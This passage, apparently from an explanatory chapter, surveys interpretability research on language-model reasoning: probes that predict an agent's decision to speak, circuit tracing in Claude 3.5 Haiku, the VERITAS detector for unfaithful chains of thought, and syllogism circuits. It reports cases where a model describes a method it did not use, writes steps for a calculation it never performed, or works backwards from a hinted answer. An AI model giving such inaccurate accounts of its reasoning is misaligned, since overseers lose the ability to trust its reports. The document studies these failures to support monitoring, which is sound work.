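Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different decision. Their agent follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak, for example to correct a wrong deadline, or stay silent. They tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on and a version they had fine-tuned to decide without thinking. The table gives the AUROC for predicting each model's decision.

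| Model | From the text alone | From activations at the prompt | From activations after the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.976 |
| Fine-tuned, no thinking | 0.621 | 0.997 | – |

Before Qwen began its chain of thought, its activations predicted its decision only slightly better than the text did, and the difference was within the margin of error. The decision remained hard to read from the activations until near the end of the chain.

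Boppana and colleagues found that a simple probe can miss information that a more complex one would find. But Mendi and Bent's simple probe predicted the fine-tuned model's decision almost perfectly at the prompt, so it could evidently detect this kind of decision. Its high score after the chain is less informative, because by then the model may have written something like "I should stay silent", and the probe could be detecting that sentence.

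Thinking also changed Qwen's behaviour a great deal. Without it, the original model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Thinking reduced this to 23.2%, but raised the share of useful moments to speak that it missed from 2.6% to 57.9%. Much of this change seems to come simply from being in thinking mode. When Mendi and Bent replaced part of the reasoning with neutral filler, many decisions reverted towards speaking. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved them back towards silence, so the content of the reasoning also had a modest effect.

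The model family probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, since both included a Qwen3 model. The tasks differ more. A prompt often makes clear whether a tool fits the request, and some When2Call prompts list no tools. Judging when to interrupt a conversation is harder, and even with thinking, Qwen's decisions were only moderately related to the correct ones. Training also matters, because fine-tuning Qwen to decide directly made its decision readable at the prompt.

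The baselines also differ. Esakkiraja and colleagues' main results don't include a classifier trained on the text alone. If such a classifier also scored above 0.90, their probe might be detecting whether a suitable tool exists rather than whether the model has decided to use it. The most likely reading of both studies is that a model can settle an easy choice while it processes the prompt but needs the chain for a harder one, much as R1 did with easy and hard questions. To test this, researchers could divide tool requests by difficulty and compare the probe with a text-only classifier on each group.

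### Tracing a calculation

Probes show that information is present but not how the model computes it. Circuit tracing is an attempt to reconstruct the computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so they replaced part of the network with a trained substitute made up of 30 million features. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 9.

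Software then calculates how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output for a single prompt. The result is an attribution graph, which researchers prune to its most important connections. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

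For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the model's answer to Sacramento. So Claude used an intermediate step that it never wrote down, although the graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

For 36 + 59, Claude used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations but developed its own way of adding.

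Claude's explanation that it carried is clear evidence that a model's description of its method can be wrong, but it came after a one-word answer, so it wasn't a chain of thought. If Claude had written out the carrying first, it could have used those steps to reach 95. Its explanation is more like those of the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings after making it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes cases in which the model wrote its steps before its answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active in the model, which matched its written working. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the written steps described a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the model. Given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that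 would lead to that answer.

The method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so it may miss a calculation that took place. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from these successes. Understanding a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort, so tracing a chain of thought with thousands of words isn't yet practical.

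### Reading activations as words

A 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues on verbalizable representations introduced a quicker way to interpret activations, called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more inclined to write, now or later. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, define it with the matrix

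J_ℓ = E[ Σ_{t′≥t} ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t} ].

Here *h_{ℓ,t}* is the activation at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *L* is the last layer. Each derivative measures how much a small change in that activation would change the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. Averaging these derivatives over ordinary text gives one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by its layer's matrix converts it to the form the last layer uses, and the model's normal output step then turns the result into word probabilities. On the Dallas prompt, a successful reading might give "Texas" a high probability at a middle layer, before the model writes "Austin".

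Wang and colleagues used the lens in VERITAS, a system that detects unfaithful chains. They compared faithful and unfaithful chains for the same questions and found the words that best separated their activations at each layer and stage. VERITAS measures how strongly a new chain's activations match these words and how the match changes along the chain. A simple classifier then labels the chain as faithful or unfaithful. Activations from faithful chains were closer to words such as "text", "provided" and "assess".

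Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on faithful chains and accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5. Across five sets of chains, VERITAS averaged 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama-3.1-8B. The best alternative methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644, respectively. VERITAS did best on chains written in response to misleading hints (0.852 and 0.884) and worst on biomedical questions (0.641 and 0.621).

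That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 chains were unfaithful and the detector classified 75% of each kind correctly, it would catch 75 unfaithful chains but also flag 225 faithful ones. Only a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

Wang and colleagues fed each finished chain through Qwen or Llama and read the resulting activations, but most of the chains came from other models. This is a more basic limitation, because VERITAS mostly measures how one model processes another's text and can't show what happened inside the model that wrote it. It could still be a useful detector if unfaithful chains have recognisable features.

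The faithfulness labels can also depend on the chain's text. In the tests with misleading hints, a chain counted as faithful if it acknowledged relying on the hint, and a careful reader could often judge that without seeing the model's activations. The language models used as judges did badly, but they were small and had reasoning turned off, so a stronger reader might close much of the gap.

### Circuits for deduction

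Most of this evidence is about when the model forms an answer, not whether it infers as people do. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* addresses deduction more directly.

The 2024 paper identifies a circuit, a set of connected components inside a model, that completes simple syllogisms in three stages. Given the premises "All robins are birds" and "All birds are animals", followed by "Therefore all robins are", the model initially tends to repeat the first premise, which would give "birds". Other components then detect that "birds" has appeared twice and suppress it. Finally, attention heads that move information between positions help produce "animals".

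Some of the components that detect the repetition are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the same text. They are called induction heads, but the name doesn't refer to inferring rules from cases.

Like a formal rule, the circuit relies more on the pattern of terms than on their meaning. It was still necessary when the syllogisms drew on everyday knowledge, although other components could add the influence of belief. But a process with only these three stages might fail where a general rule would not. If the premises were "All robins are birds" and "All penguins are birds", suppressing the repeated word could leave "penguins" as the answer, which doesn't follow. None of the three stages corresponds to imagining alternative situations or looking for a counterexample, as mental-model theory proposes people do. The circuit completes the syllogism without a written chain of thought,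 so a model that writes out its steps might deduce differently.

The Dallas case is some evidence that a model can combine two premises through an intermediate conclusion, as a person might. Lindsey and colleagues also found a simple case of abduction. Claude read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. Features for pre-eclampsia became active even though the prompt never named the condition, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances, a common sign. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. The order of steps resembles a doctor's reasoning, but this was one textbook case, and the graph left out much of the computation.

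The evidence for induction is thinner. The temporary answers that Scalena and colleagues found show that models can drop one candidate for another, but most of the problems had a definite solution and didn't require finding a rule from examples. A closer test would use a task like the number machine that prints multiples of 10. Researchers could look for activations that represent each possible rule, check whether their strength changes with each new number as Bayes' rule predicts, and then steer those activations to see whether the model's next guess changes.
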